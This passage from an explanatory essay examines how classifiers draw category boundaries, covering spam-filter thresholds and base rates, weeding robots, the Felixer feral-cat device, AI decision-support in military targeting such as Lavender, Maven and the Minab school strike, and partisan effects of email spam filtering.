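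The calculation assumes that the scores are well calibrated. Suppose a filter gives 100 messages a score of 0.95 but only 70 of them are spam. If hiding a legitimate message is ten times as bad as delivering spam, hiding all 100 does 300 units of harm (30 × 10) and delivering them all does 70. The filter would still hide them, because 0.95 is above the threshold of 0.91. *A Machine-learning based Probabilistic Perspective on Dynamic Security Assessment* (2019) reports the same problem in software that predicts whether an electricity grid can withstand a fault. Cost-based thresholds reduced the risk when the scores were calibrated. Without calibration the risk was high, especially when one error cost much more than the other.

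The calculation also assumes that someone can compare the two costs. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* notes that people usually don't know them precisely. A builder can handle some of this uncertainty by checking whether the decisions change across a range of ratios. The problem is harder when the errors harm different people, or when someone rejects the comparison altogether. A person might believe, for instance, that no number of missed enemy fighters could justify killing one civilian by mistake. As the cost of a false positive grows without limit, the threshold approaches 1, and the formula becomes a ban on acting without certainty. People who disagree about the ratio will get different thresholds, and the formula doesn't determine whose ratio to use. It also leaves out a third option, passing the case to a person, which has its own costs.

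### When the category is rare

A classifier can make few mistakes overall and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. If 10,000 people in a population of 1,000,000 belong to the category, a classifier might find 90 per cent of them and wrongly flag 1 per cent of the other 990,000. It would then flag 9,000 people correctly and 9,900 wrongly, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

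| Share of the population in the category | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |

In the middle row, the classifier labels 98.9 per cent of the population correctly, slightly less than the 99 per cent it would if it flagged nobody.

Whether the classifier is worth using also depends on how much harm each kind of error causes. If both errors cause one unit of harm, acting on every flag causes 10,900 units (9,900 from wrong flags and 1,000 from missed members), while flagging nobody causes 10,000. If a wrong flag is ten times as harmful as a missed member, acting on every flag causes 100,000 units and flagging nobody still causes 10,000. If a missed member is ten times as harmful as a wrong flag, acting on every flag causes 19,900 units and flagging nobody causes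 100,000.

Builders can overlook this because they often train and test on data in which the category is much more common than in real life. Sheth and colleagues describe a project on extremism that used 538 extremist accounts and 538 others. On a half-and-half sample, the imaginary classifier's flags would be correct about 99 per cent of the time. Sheth and colleagues warn that a classifier with very precise results on balanced data can still raise many false alarms among ordinary users.

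### When nobody decides

Builders must also decide what happens when nobody steps in. If a spam filter breaks down, the mail program can deliver everything or hold everything back, and the provider has to choose in advance which error to accept. The hospital's software put patients in the top 3 per cent forward for the programme by default. Patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles got a place only if a doctor acted on the referral, and the software prompted nobody about patients below the 55th.

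The doctors received extra information about the patients, so they could correct the scores. Obermeyer and colleagues found that 19.2 per cent of the patients who enrolled were Black, although administrative rules also affected who could join. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have made the figure 18.3 per cent, and picking those with the worst predicted health from the same groups would have made it 26.9 per cent.

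## What makes a plant a weed or an animal a pest?

A weed is a plant that somebody does not want where it is growing. The category is not botanical, so even a crop can be a weed. If a farmer misses a potato at harvest and it sprouts in the next year's wheat, it is a weed, although it is genetically identical to the potatoes the farmer sold.

### Anything that is not the crop

No farmer could judge every seedling in a field, so the builders of weeding machines use a proxy, as the manufacturer of the hospital algorithm did with costs. The machines treat any plant other than the crop as a weed. Cameras photograph the ground as the machine moves, software identifies the crop, and a nozzle sprays the other plants. A laser weeder burns them with a beam instead.

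The weed scientists Bagavathiannan and von Redwitz (2025) accept in *Precision agriculture can foster cropland weed diversity and protect endangered species* that sorting plants into crop and non-crop can be enough for ordinary precision weeding. Treating every non-crop plant as a weed is practical because the farmer knows what they sowed, the crop usually stands in rows, and the developer has to teach the software only one species. The software should still classify a weed that never appeared in the training photographs as a weed, because it is not the crop.

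But the proxy also counts plants that do the crop no harm as weeds. Pheasant's eye, a red-flowered plant that used to grow among the corn in southern England, is now very rare in Britain. If a sprayer killed the last one in a county, a test of the machine would count that as a correct decision. The farmer would also be less likely to notice the loss than that of a sugar beet killed by mistake, which leaves a visible gap in the row.

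### Weeds worth keeping

Beetles and birds eat weed seeds, and many birds feed their chicks on insects that live on weeds. Bagavathiannan and von Redwitz cite a study from central Germany in which the average number of weed species inside fields halved from the 1950s and 60s to 2009. Over the same period, a few species that compete strongly with crops and thrive on fertiliser became more dominant, including some of the worst weeds for farmers.

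Bagavathiannan and von Redwitz credit Merfield with naming the harmless plants *aliae plantae*, Latin for "other plants". To spare them, a machine has to detect more about each plant than whether it is the crop. Zingsheim and Döring proposed in 2024 that growers should choose which weeds to conserve based on the weeds' traits, and Bagavathiannan and von Redwitz turn this idea into a scheme for deciding what to do with each plant.

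In one scheme, software identifies a plant's species, and the plant then gets a rating for how important it is to remove. The rating depends partly on the species: how strongly it competes with the crop, how readily it becomes resistant to herbicides, and what it offers wildlife. It also depends on circumstances such as how many other weeds are nearby and how close the plant is to the crop row. The grower chooses a cut-off, and the machine removes every plant rated above it. The law can override the ratings by protecting endangered plants or requiring growers to destroy invasive ones.

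Suppose a field pansy gets a rating of 55 in a row of young wheat and 20 in a bare patch where the wheat has failed. A grower with a cut-off of 40 would kill only the pansy in the row, while a neighbour with a cut-off of 60 would keep both.

These ratings are different from a classifier's scores. A score of 0.9 means that the plant is probably a pansy, while a rating of 90 means that it should be removed. Keeping the two numbers separate helps a grower who disagrees with the result see whether the software has misidentified the plant or whether the ratings reflect priorities the grower doesn't share. Researchers can measure how much a pansy reduces the wheat yield and how many insects it feeds, but they can't measure how much wheat an insect is worth, so whoever combines the traits into one rating has to decide.

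Government payments can also affect the decision, and Bagavathiannan and von Redwitz list them among the reasons for choosing a particular cut-off. European programmes reward farmers for plant diversity inside their fields, whereas the United States mostly pays them to set land aside, which cost more than $1.77 billion in 2023. The same robot might therefore spare a cornflower in Germany and kill one in Texas, though the plant behaves the same way in both places.

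### The farmer's reply

A farmer may answer that weeds reduce the harvest, and that those left alive this year will produce seed for the next. There is some evidence that diverse mixtures of weeds reduce crop yields less than a single dominant species does, but this is little help to a farmer whose field already has a dominant species. Palmer amaranth has become resistant to several herbicides in the southern United States, and one plant can produce hundreds of thousands of seeds.

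Bagavathiannan and von Redwitz largely agree about such species, and would not let growers tolerate any of them. They also criticise an older rule under which farmers leave weeds alone until the loss expected that season justifies treatment. The weeds that remain are not necessarily the useful ones, and those that survive spraying are especially likely to carry resistance genes. This is a strong argument against leaving weeds at random, but a weaker one against deliberately sparing a pansy.

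Lasers and hoes would not select for herbicide resistance, but they could select for weeds that the camera system misclassifies as the crop. Hand weeding has already had a similar effect in Asian rice fields, where some barnyard grass closely resembles rice.

The scheme is still a proposal. Existing collections of weed photographs mostly cover the troublesome species, so software trained on them would probably be worst at recognising the plants the scheme is meant to save. Phone apps can name thousands of wild plants, but a clear picture of a flower is much easier to identify than a seedling half hidden under a beet leaf. A machine that maps the whole field before weeding can take each plant's neighbours into account, while a faster one that decides as it drives may have to rely on the species alone. BonnBot-I Plus, a robot that University of Bonn researchers tested in sugar beet fields,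 is an early attempt to make weeding decisions with biodiversity in mind.

### How a Felixer recognises a cat

Animals become pests much as plants become weeds, by damaging something that people value. The law can make the category look simpler. NSW EPA's *Pesticide Control (1080 Felixer Cartridge) Order 2022* (2022), which regulates the Felixer's poison in New South Wales, defines a "vertebrate pest" as a target species named on the product's approved label or in a permit. Because this definition is based on species, it does not distinguish one cat from another.

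Rickards, Read and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?*, explain how the older, laser-based models detect cats. Four laser sensors form a diamond. A passing animal must break two of the beams at the same moment and at about the same distance. It must not be tall enough to break the top beam, and it may block the bottom one only as briefly as a walking cat's legs would. Its speed must also be about right. The device therefore treats anything of a certain height, with a gap under its belly and moving at a walk, as a cat. The kangaroos that the Felixer fired at in the desert trial were moving slowly on all fours.

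Rickards and colleagues tested the device without poison, mainly in Tasmania, where they were worried about quolls, spotted marsupials that can be as big as a cat. It classified only one of 507 passing spotted-tailed quolls as a target, and none of 154 eastern quolls, probably because quolls have shorter legs and tend to run. But it classified Tasmanian devils, an endangered species, as targets in 23.1 per cent of 528 passes, compared with about 48 per cent for cats. A manager who relied on the desert results would not have expected this. Most of the testing used a loose setting, and newer models add an AI camera, so the current figure for devils may be much lower.

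### What a setting costs

The desert trial produced figures for a stricter setting, called conservative mode, and a looser standard mode. Cats and kangaroos passed the devices about equally often. For every 1,000 passes by each, switching from conservative to standard mode would have meant about 200 more shots at cats and 18 more at kangaroos, or about 11 extra shots at cats for each extra shot at a kangaroo.

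Choosing a setting, like choosing a spam threshold, implies a judgment about how bad one error is compared with another. By requiring conservative mode for the first 24 months, the parks service acted as if one shot at a kangaroo were worse than 11 missed shots at cats. It probably didn't believe that, since these kangaroos tolerate the poison well. But this was the first use of poisoned Felixers in the state, nobody yet had these figures, and more than 50 other species lived in the area. The ratio is also as uncertain as the kangaroo figures behind it, and it would change with the site. If ten kangaroos passed for every cat, standard mode would shoot at only about one more cat for each extra kangaroo it shot at.

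The harm from each error also varies. Going by the lethal dose that Rickards and colleagues give for eastern grey kangaroos, a single cartridge contains enough poison to give a 27 kg animal an even chance of dying. A red kangaroo of similar weight would need about ten times as much for the same risk. A Felixer often gets another chance to shoot a cat it missed, but the cat can do a lot of damage in the meantime. During the desert trial, a young cat that got into a fenced sanctuary walked past Felixers six times before one fired at it, and the cat died 30 days after staff detected it.

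Pedler and colleagues report that the Felixer was 99.93 per cent accurate at leaving non-targets alone. That figure is high partly because the non-targets included thousands of mice and 2,389 vehicles, which are easy to tell from a cat. The error rate for kangaroos was about 0.7 per cent across both modes. Even so, the Felixer sorts animals far better than poisoned bait, which any hungry animal can take. They cite trials in Queensland in which feral cats ate only 3.1 per cent of the baits laid for them, while 11 other species took enough bait to receive a lethal dose.

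John Read, an author of both the desert and the Tasmanian studies, runs the company that develops the Felixer, and Katherine Moseby, another author of the desert study, is a shareholder through a related firm. Pedler and colleagues state that the two helped with the study's design and the manuscript, but did not collect or analyse the Felixer data or have the final say over the text. Both studies include results that are awkward for the company, such as those on Tasmanian devils and the frequent breakdowns in the desert. This makes it less likely that the researchers deliberately flattered the device, but trials by people with no stake in it would still be more convincing.

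A catchment council in Western Australia ran one such trial, without poison, around a woodland reserve. *Felixer™ Feral Cat Grooming Trap Study* (Bettink, Townsend and Durack, 2023) reports that units fitted with AI cameras classified cats as targets in 42 per cent of 826 passes, even in conservative mode. They also classified eight lambs as targets, but no native animals.

### Half a per cent of what?

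An Australian guidance page, *Feral cat management tool*, tells users to run each Felixer in photo-only mode for at least two weeks before loading any poison. They must not load it if the device has misclassified more than 0.5 per cent of "off-target species" as targets. The NSW Government Gazette's *Order granting exemption under section 115* (2025), which covers a national park in western Sydney, sets a similar condition. Neither text specifies whether the limit applies to each species separately or to all of them combined.

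The eight mistakes with lambs came from 683 passes by sheep, an error rate of 1.2 per cent, well over the limit. But the Western Australian units recorded 1,753 passes by everything other than cats and foxes, which brings the pooled error rate to just under 0.5 per cent. That total includes 164 passes by magpie-larks, small birds that no one would expect the device to mistake for a cat. A limit for each species makes more sense, because more passes by magpie-larks would have lowered the pooled rate without making lambs any safer.

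A limit for each species would be harder to test. If a device makes no mistakes in *n* independent passes, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, because at that rate there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no mistakes. To be reasonably sure that the rate for one species is below 0.5 per cent, a ranger would need about 600 passes by that species without an error. The Tasmanian researchers recorded only 25 wombat passes in their whole study, and three of those wombats counted as targets.

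### Whose cat is it?

Better recognition can protect lambs, but a photograph doesn't show whether a cat has an owner. Bettink and colleagues tried to solve this with Bluetooth tags on the collars of two farm cats. When a tag comes within 30 metres, the Felixer switches itself off for a minute. The device classified the tagged cats as targets ten times, and the tags blocked it every time. One of the cats then lost its collar, and an armed device would have had no way to distinguish it from a feral cat. The tags can also cause the opposite error, since a feral cat that walked past during that minute would be safe.

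Bettink and colleagues call cats feral when they live in the wild, independently of humans. But their devices photographed many cats around farm sheds, where landholders often keep cats to control mice. The photographs could not show which of these cats, if any, were feral. Bettink and colleagues still recommend placing Felixers near farm buildings, because so many cats pass there.

Regulators mostly deal with the problem by controlling where the device is used. Users must normally keep it at least 150 metres from homes. In the Sydney park, the NSW Government Gazette order reduces this to 20 metres, but only inside an intact predator-proof fence that staff inspect every day. The camera cannot tell pets from feral cats, but a pet is unlikely to get inside the fence. According to Dempster's *New Felixer Cartridge Approved to Control Feral Cats in Victoria*, Victoria allows Felixers only on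 specified public land, and land managers need a permit.

Under the NSW EPA order, users must also warn landholders within a kilometre at least 72 hours in advance and advise them to keep their pets away. This leaves owners with part of the risk of a mistake. A pet cat that gets out at night without a tag may be killed as feral, even if its owner is out looking for it.

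## Who counts as a combatant when software proposes the targets?

Drone footage of a man in ordinary clothes doesn't show whether he belongs to an armed group. Most states have agreed to written rules about whom they may attack in war and what they must do when they are unsure.

### Fighters, farmers and cooks

The central text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions. Under it, nearly all members of a state's armed forces are combatants. The enemy may attack them even while they sleep, unless they have surrendered or are too badly hurt to fight. Everyone else is a civilian and loses protection only while taking a direct part in hostilities. A farmer who buries a mine in a road for one side is a lawful target while doing it, but not while harvesting wheat the next week.

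The treaty doesn't define "direct part". In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross published guidance with three conditions. The act must be likely to damage one side's military operations or to harm protected people or property, it must cause that harm directly, and the person must be acting for one side against another. Driving ammunition to a firing position at the front meets all three, but making the ammunition in a factory fails the second because the harm comes several steps later.

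The guidance also covers armed groups that belong to no state. An army may attack a member of such a group at any time if that member's continuing job is to fight, but the group's cook or accountant remains a civilian. Kenneth Watkin, a former head of the Canadian military's legal branch, objected that this favours armed groups, since a cook in a national army is a lawful target. Philip Alston, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, worried instead that if an army may attack people for their role, and not only for what they are doing at the time, it might kill someone who has already left the group.

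Watkin and the Red Cross could therefore study the same complete record of the cook and classify the cook differently. More surveillance would not resolve their disagreement, because it is about the definition of a combatant.

### How much doubt?

Under Article 50 of the Protocol, an attacker who is in doubt about whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one. The article doesn't specify how much doubt is enough. If the slightest doubt counted, the probability threshold for classifying someone as a combatant would be 1, and an army could hardly ever attack a person out of uniform. When it ratified the Protocol, Britain declared that the rule applies only where substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information. The United States has never ratified the Protocol, and the Pentagon used to deny in its law of war manual that any such legal presumption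 existed. It revised the manual in July 2023, and commanders must now presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

Article 57 requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the targets are not civilians, so a commander may not avoid doubt by not looking very hard. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, the legal scholar Wolf (2025) writes that this duty probably binds even states outside the treaty, as customary law.

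"Feasible" needs interpretation too. Wolf takes it to mean that an army must adopt a precaution when the benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage, such as delay or fighters who escape. Suppose a slower calculation would halve the number of people whom software wrongly proposes as targets. If 200 out of every 1,000 proposals are wrong, the slower calculation prevents 100 mistakes. If only 10 are wrong, it prevents five, for the same delay. The law might therefore require it only in the first case. This interpretation makes the duty workable, but it leaves the army to weigh the benefit to civilians against its own military disadvantage.

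### Five stages

Wolf writes about decision support systems, which propose targets and leave the final decision to a person. Wolf divides the work into stages to find where such a system can go wrong. The errors in the table are invented examples.

| Stage | The decision | An error that could kill a civilian |
|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | Which class of people the army may attack | The army includes an armed group's tax collectors |
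| Method | Whether soldiers, analysts or software will sort people into the class | A commander picks a fast tool that makes more mistakes than the analysts did |
| Features | Which signs count as evidence of membership | Frequent calls to a fighter count, and his dentist calls him often |
| Classification | Whether a particular person belongs to the class | A fault in the software inflates a score, and a tired officer approves it |
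| Identification and location | Whether the person in view is the one on the list | The man on the list has given his phone to his brother |

Wolf argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage, because carelessness at one stage can undo the care taken at another. In 1999, for example, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had confused it with a different building, not because anyone had decided that an embassy was a lawful target.

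Errors in the first stage are the hardest for an engineer to notice. If an army decides it may attack everyone on an armed group's payroll, which lists 400 fighters and 600 clerks and teachers, software that finds half of each exposes 300 clerks and teachers to attack. Better software that finds everyone exposes all 600. Neither version would produce false positives in a test, because everyone it flagged was on the payroll. The better version endangers twice as many civilians because the mistake is in the definition of the class, and the test measures accuracy only against that definition.

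The third stage exists because armies can rarely observe what makes someone a lawful target. Soldiers are combatants because they belong to the armed forces. Their uniform is only what Wolf calls a proxy feature, meaning a sign that goes along with membership. Uniforms are a very good proxy between two regular armies, but fighters who hide among civilians don't wear them, so their enemies have to combine weaker signs.

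One of Wolf's examples uses ten such signs. Someone who shows all ten has a 90 per cent chance of belonging to the class, and someone who shows nine has perhaps an 80 or 75 per cent chance, depending on which is missing. In another example, if the army flags only people who show every sign, 99 per cent of those it flags may be real targets, but it may miss half of all real targets because they don't fit the pattern. If it also flagged people who show 90 per cent of the signs, it would catch more fighters but also more civilians.

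The signs the software uses to identify fighters may also be unreliable in a new region. If the fighters in the training data come mostly from one ethnic group, the software may treat ethnicity as a sign of being a fighter. If it were then used in a region where the civilians also belong to that group, it would flag many of them.

### What +972 Magazine reported about Lavender

In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, described software called Lavender, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. By its account, Lavender rated almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be fighters for Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Engineers had trained it on data about known members. The signs of membership reportedly included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses,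 which civilians displaced by bombing also do. Anyone rated above a threshold went on a list of potential targets, which at one point reportedly included 37,000 people.

One officer told the magazine that the number of targets kept changing because it depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. When the army used a broad definition, the software proposed police officers and civil defence workers, whom the law normally treats as civilians. Another source said that the training data had included civil defence workers as examples of operatives. If so, some of the errors came from the definition of the class, and a better algorithm would have made those errors more consistently.

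The magazine also reported that officers had checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 10 per cent of them wrong. If that held for the whole list, some 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on it by mistake. That is fewer than 2 in every 1,000 residents, so one could also say the software was right about more than 99.8 per cent of the people who did not belong on the list. Both figures depend on what the officers counted as correct. They reportedly checked whether a person was linked to Hamas, so a civil defence worker employed by the group could have counted as a correct target.

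Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name and checked only that the target was male, because they knew of no female operatives. Wolf uses this to illustrate a useful kind of review, in which a person checks a feature that the software has not already used. This check could catch women flagged by mistake, but not a man flagged because he was using a fighter's old phone. A second program, Where's Daddy?, then reportedly alerted officers when the targeted man reached home. Attacking him there also endangers his family, who are covered by a separate legal duty to limit harm to bystanders.

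Israel disputes this account. Its military said it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Wolf calls the facts debated and does not assume that anyone used Lavender as the magazine described. Outsiders cannot determine which account is right without access to the software and the records of what the officers did, so the magazine's report is better evidence of how such a system could go wrong than of how many people this one killed.

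### Maven in Somalia

There is more public data about Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to detect objects such as vehicles in footage from drones and other sensors. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), an investigation for The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, used Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in Somalia to compare the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) sets out the results. The last row of the table follows from the first two.

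| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths comes from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had remained as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect the higher toll per strike. The share of strikes that hurt civilians also rose, from roughly nine out of 64 to just over 30 out of 153, but a difference of that size could be due to chance.

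Maven may have contributed to the increase in strikes, since one of its purposes was to find more targets faster. But other things changed at about the same time. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. Officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. The looser rules also applied during the last nine months of the "before" period, so the comparison does not isolate their effect either. The Pentagon keeps secret how many strikes used Maven.

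Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support that conclusion, but they do not show that Maven increased harm, and Bot Mutiny notes that the investigation does not claim it did. Palantir makes the Maven Smart System, the software officers use to run these tools. The company replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The published article includes no Pentagon response.

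The official record would be a poor basis for measuring errors. The Intercept (2019) describes a strike in April 2018 after which US Africa Command announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later, the command admitted that two of the five were a woman and a child. There is no evidence that Maven was involved in that strike. But if a military labels the people it kills as combatants unless someone proves otherwise, its statistics will omit false positives, and any software it evaluates against them will seem more accurate than it is.

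Shabibi also describes a 2019 strike in Syria, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. The software was right that there was a vehicle, but detecting one is much easier than deciding whether its passengers are combatants.

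Even detection was unreliable in the early years. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, and under 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather, while human analysts identified 84 per cent. Those figures are old for AI, so current versions may do far better.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) reports that at least 157 people died, including 120 schoolchildren, though some counts are higher.

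The reporting on the Pentagon's inquiry points to outdated records, whereas much of the public debate was about whether AI had mistaken the school for a military building. The building used to lie inside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up to separate the two, and that the watchtowers near the building later disappeared. The school gained three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. The New York Times (2026) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency's records still labelled it a military target when they reached Central Command, the headquarters running the war. According to the legal site Just Security, officers there reportedly worked out the coordinates from those records without checking them against recent images.

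An American analyst had noticed the changes by 2019. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports, reports that the analyst's note went into a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command had expected the Maven Smart System to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets, but a spokesperson for Palantir, which supplies the system, said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence.

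Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions from this. The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, mentions only AI, but the article lists outdated intelligence, old images and staffing cuts alongside overreliance on AI. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* expected that the compound had been on a target list the United States had compiled over decades.

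The error was in the label on one building. The label may well have been correct when someone first entered it, but nobody changed it afterwards. The class itself was not wrong, since a naval base is a lawful target, and none of this reporting shows that software classified a picture of a school as a military base. A more accurate image classifier could have helped only if someone had run it on a new picture and compared the result with the database.

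Woodcock and Dorsey accept that AI may not have created the faulty record, but argue that it turned bad data into attacks faster than people could check it. They cite reports that American forces struck about 5,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the campaign, or roughly 52 an hour, and hope eventually to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, even one bad record in a thousand would put a wrong target on the list each hour. Such speed is a good reason to worry about the next war, but it explains Minab less well. A slower campaign would have given officers more time to check the record, but it had already been wrong for about ten years, and a former intelligence analyst has said that the agency routinely missed its own deadline of checking developed targets every three to five years.

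The legal question doesn't depend on whether a person or a program made the mistake. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, and comparing a building with a recent satellite image is easily feasible. Woodcock and Dorsey go further, arguing that relying on data known to be outdated is reckless rather than accidental. That argument depends on who knew the data was outdated, since an analyst's knowledge is not automatically the commander's. However, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that senior officials bypassed repeated warnings that old intelligence needed to be verified again.

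The evidence still comes largely from anonymous officials. By late September the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike, and in October Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described plans to withhold the inquiry's report until after the November elections.

### Could such software protect civilians?

Minab also supports the case for using more software. People had the right information about the school for years but failed to connect it. A program that compared every entry on a target list with recent images and public websites might have detected the sports field within seconds. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Lawfare, another legal site, blames the Pentagon's process for selecting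 targets and argues that the military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and reduce civilian harm. Wolf sees no inherent reason for software to produce more false positives than people do.

The case is strongest for software that can only stop an attack. If it wrongly flags a barracks as a possible school, an officer loses some time looking at another picture. If it misses a real school, the military is no worse off than without the software, provided that officers keep making their own checks. False positives do much more harm when a program proposes targets, and such a program can increase the total harm even as it becomes more accurate. An army that cuts its error rate from 10 to 5 per cent but attacks 300 targets instead of 100 makes 15 mistakes instead of 10.

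Whether the software protects civilians also depends on what it replaces. Human Rights Watch (2026) points out that American forces had improved their procedures in recent years by using several intelligence sources, having specialist teams advise on nearby civilians, and confirming that a target was lawful before anyone approved a strike. Software that gives those teams more information could save lives. That benefit may vanish if a government cuts the teams because it has the software and leaves an officer to approve whatever appears on a screen. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

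### Would a treaty on autonomous weapons cover these systems?

In November 2026 governments at a UN conference on conventional weapons considered whether to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. Such a treaty might not cover systems that propose targets. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Shabibi's article, the UN's definition covers a weapon only if one system both selects the target and strikes it. Maven and Lavender would fall outside that definition because a person decides whether to attack, even if the officer's review of a Lavender target took 20 seconds. Unless governments widened the definition, a treaty would leave such systems subject only to existing law, including the duties to treat people whose status is in doubt as civilians and to verify every target.

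## Where does unwanted speech begin?

Whether a message counts as spam or hate speech depends partly on who sent it, who received it and how they are connected. A classifier often receives only the text of the message, which leaves out most of this information.

### From bulk mail to unwanted mail

Early campaigners against spam defined it by how people sent it. The anti-spam organisation Spamhaus still calls a message spam if it is bulk and unsolicited, whatever it contains. This definition includes a charity's appeal to a million strangers but excludes a fraudster's letter to one victim.

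An email provider can count the copies of a message, but it can't see whether the recipient agreed to receive it, for example by ticking a box on a shop's website. Engineers therefore looked for signs of spam in the messages themselves. In 2002 the programmer Paul Graham described a filter that compared the words in about 4,000 spam messages with those in 4,000 legitimate ones. The code for bright red text was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic word. Graham counted every word in the legitimate mail twice to make the filter less likely to block real messages, because he thought losing one was much worse than seeing an advertisement.

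The definition of spam has also changed. *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (Iqbal, Khan and colleagues, 2022) contrasts older definitions, in which spam is uninvited email from a sender with no connection to the recipient, with Google's, in which spam is any email the user does not want. By Google's definition, a newsletter someone signed up for can become spam once they tire of it, and the same issue can be spam for one subscriber but not for another.

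### Campaign email

These definitions conflict when applied to political fundraising. Before the 2020 American elections, Iqbal and colleagues opened 102 accounts with Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo and signed them up for email from 236 candidates. The accounts received 318,108 messages over five months. The researchers left 22 accounts on each service untouched to see how the filters behaved without user interaction.

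In those accounts, Gmail sent 67.6 per cent of the messages from right-wing candidates to the spam folder, but only 8.2 per cent of those from left-wing candidates. Outlook sent most messages from both sides to spam, but more of the left's (95.8 per cent) than the right's (75.4 per cent). Yahoo also sent more of the left's messages to spam, by 14.2 per cent.

Whether these decisions were mistakes depends on the definition of spam. The accounts were subscribed to all of this mail, so by the older definitions every hidden message was a false positive, and Outlook was the worst of the three. The study is good evidence that the filters treated the parties differently, but it can't show how often Gmail was wrong by Google's definition, because the untouched accounts had no users who could want or not want the messages. Muhammad Shahzad, one of the researchers, told The Washington Post in 2022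 that Gmail's bias almost disappeared once the team simulated users who moved messages in and out of the spam folder.

Google said that it did not filter by political affiliation and that its filters reflected what users did. Some evidence supports a non-political cause. Gmail hid a larger share of each side's mail in weeks when that side sent more of it. In *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters* (Greenwood, 2026), Eric Wilson of the Republican-aligned Center for Campaign Innovation credits the Democrats with better email infrastructure, an advantage that "had nothing to do with their message or candidates". A filter that ignores politics can still harm one party more if that party's campaigns send mail in ways that resemble spam, much as the hospital algorithm disadvantaged Black patients without using race.

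Republicans have had little success with formal complaints. The Republican National Committee sued Google in 2022, and it and two other party committees complained to the Federal Election Commission that the filtering helped Democrats. The commission dismissed the complaint in January 2023, and a federal court later dismissed the lawsuit. In August 2025, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson warned Google's parent company that partisan filtering might break consumer protection law.

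Barrabi (2026), in *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year*, reports two academics' estimate that filtering by the three services cost Republican candidates $117 million during parts of 2025. They base it on 142,126 missing first-time donations, or more than $800 each. That is a lot for a first gift made in response to an email, so the total may be too high.

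In August 2026 Google announced that, from 8 September, candidates, parties and political committees could become "verified senders", whose mail bypasses the spam filter as long as it follows Google's policies. Greenwood reports that they must register with an election authority and pass identity checks. They must also keep their spam rate below 0.3 per cent, so a campaign that sends 100,000 messages in two weeks must draw fewer than 300 spam reports. Horne (2026), in *Gmail is making it a little harder for you to ignore political fundraising emails*, points out that the programme began less than two months before the midterm elections.

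For these senders, the boundary now depends mainly on complaints. Someone who deletes ten appeals a day in annoyance but never presses the spam button is counted as content to receive them. A shop with equally few complaints cannot join the programme, so Google has judged that political mail deserves a better chance of reaching people than advertising does. Nobody could have derived that judgement from email data, though it is easy to defend in a democracy.

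### The same word as insult and greeting

Gay men sometimes greet one another with a slur that strangers shout at them in the street. Linguists call it reclamation when members of a group take over a slur and use it among themselves with pride or affection. The word can still hurt them when others use it. A friend who overhears the greeting will usually understand it, but a moderator who sees only the text may not.

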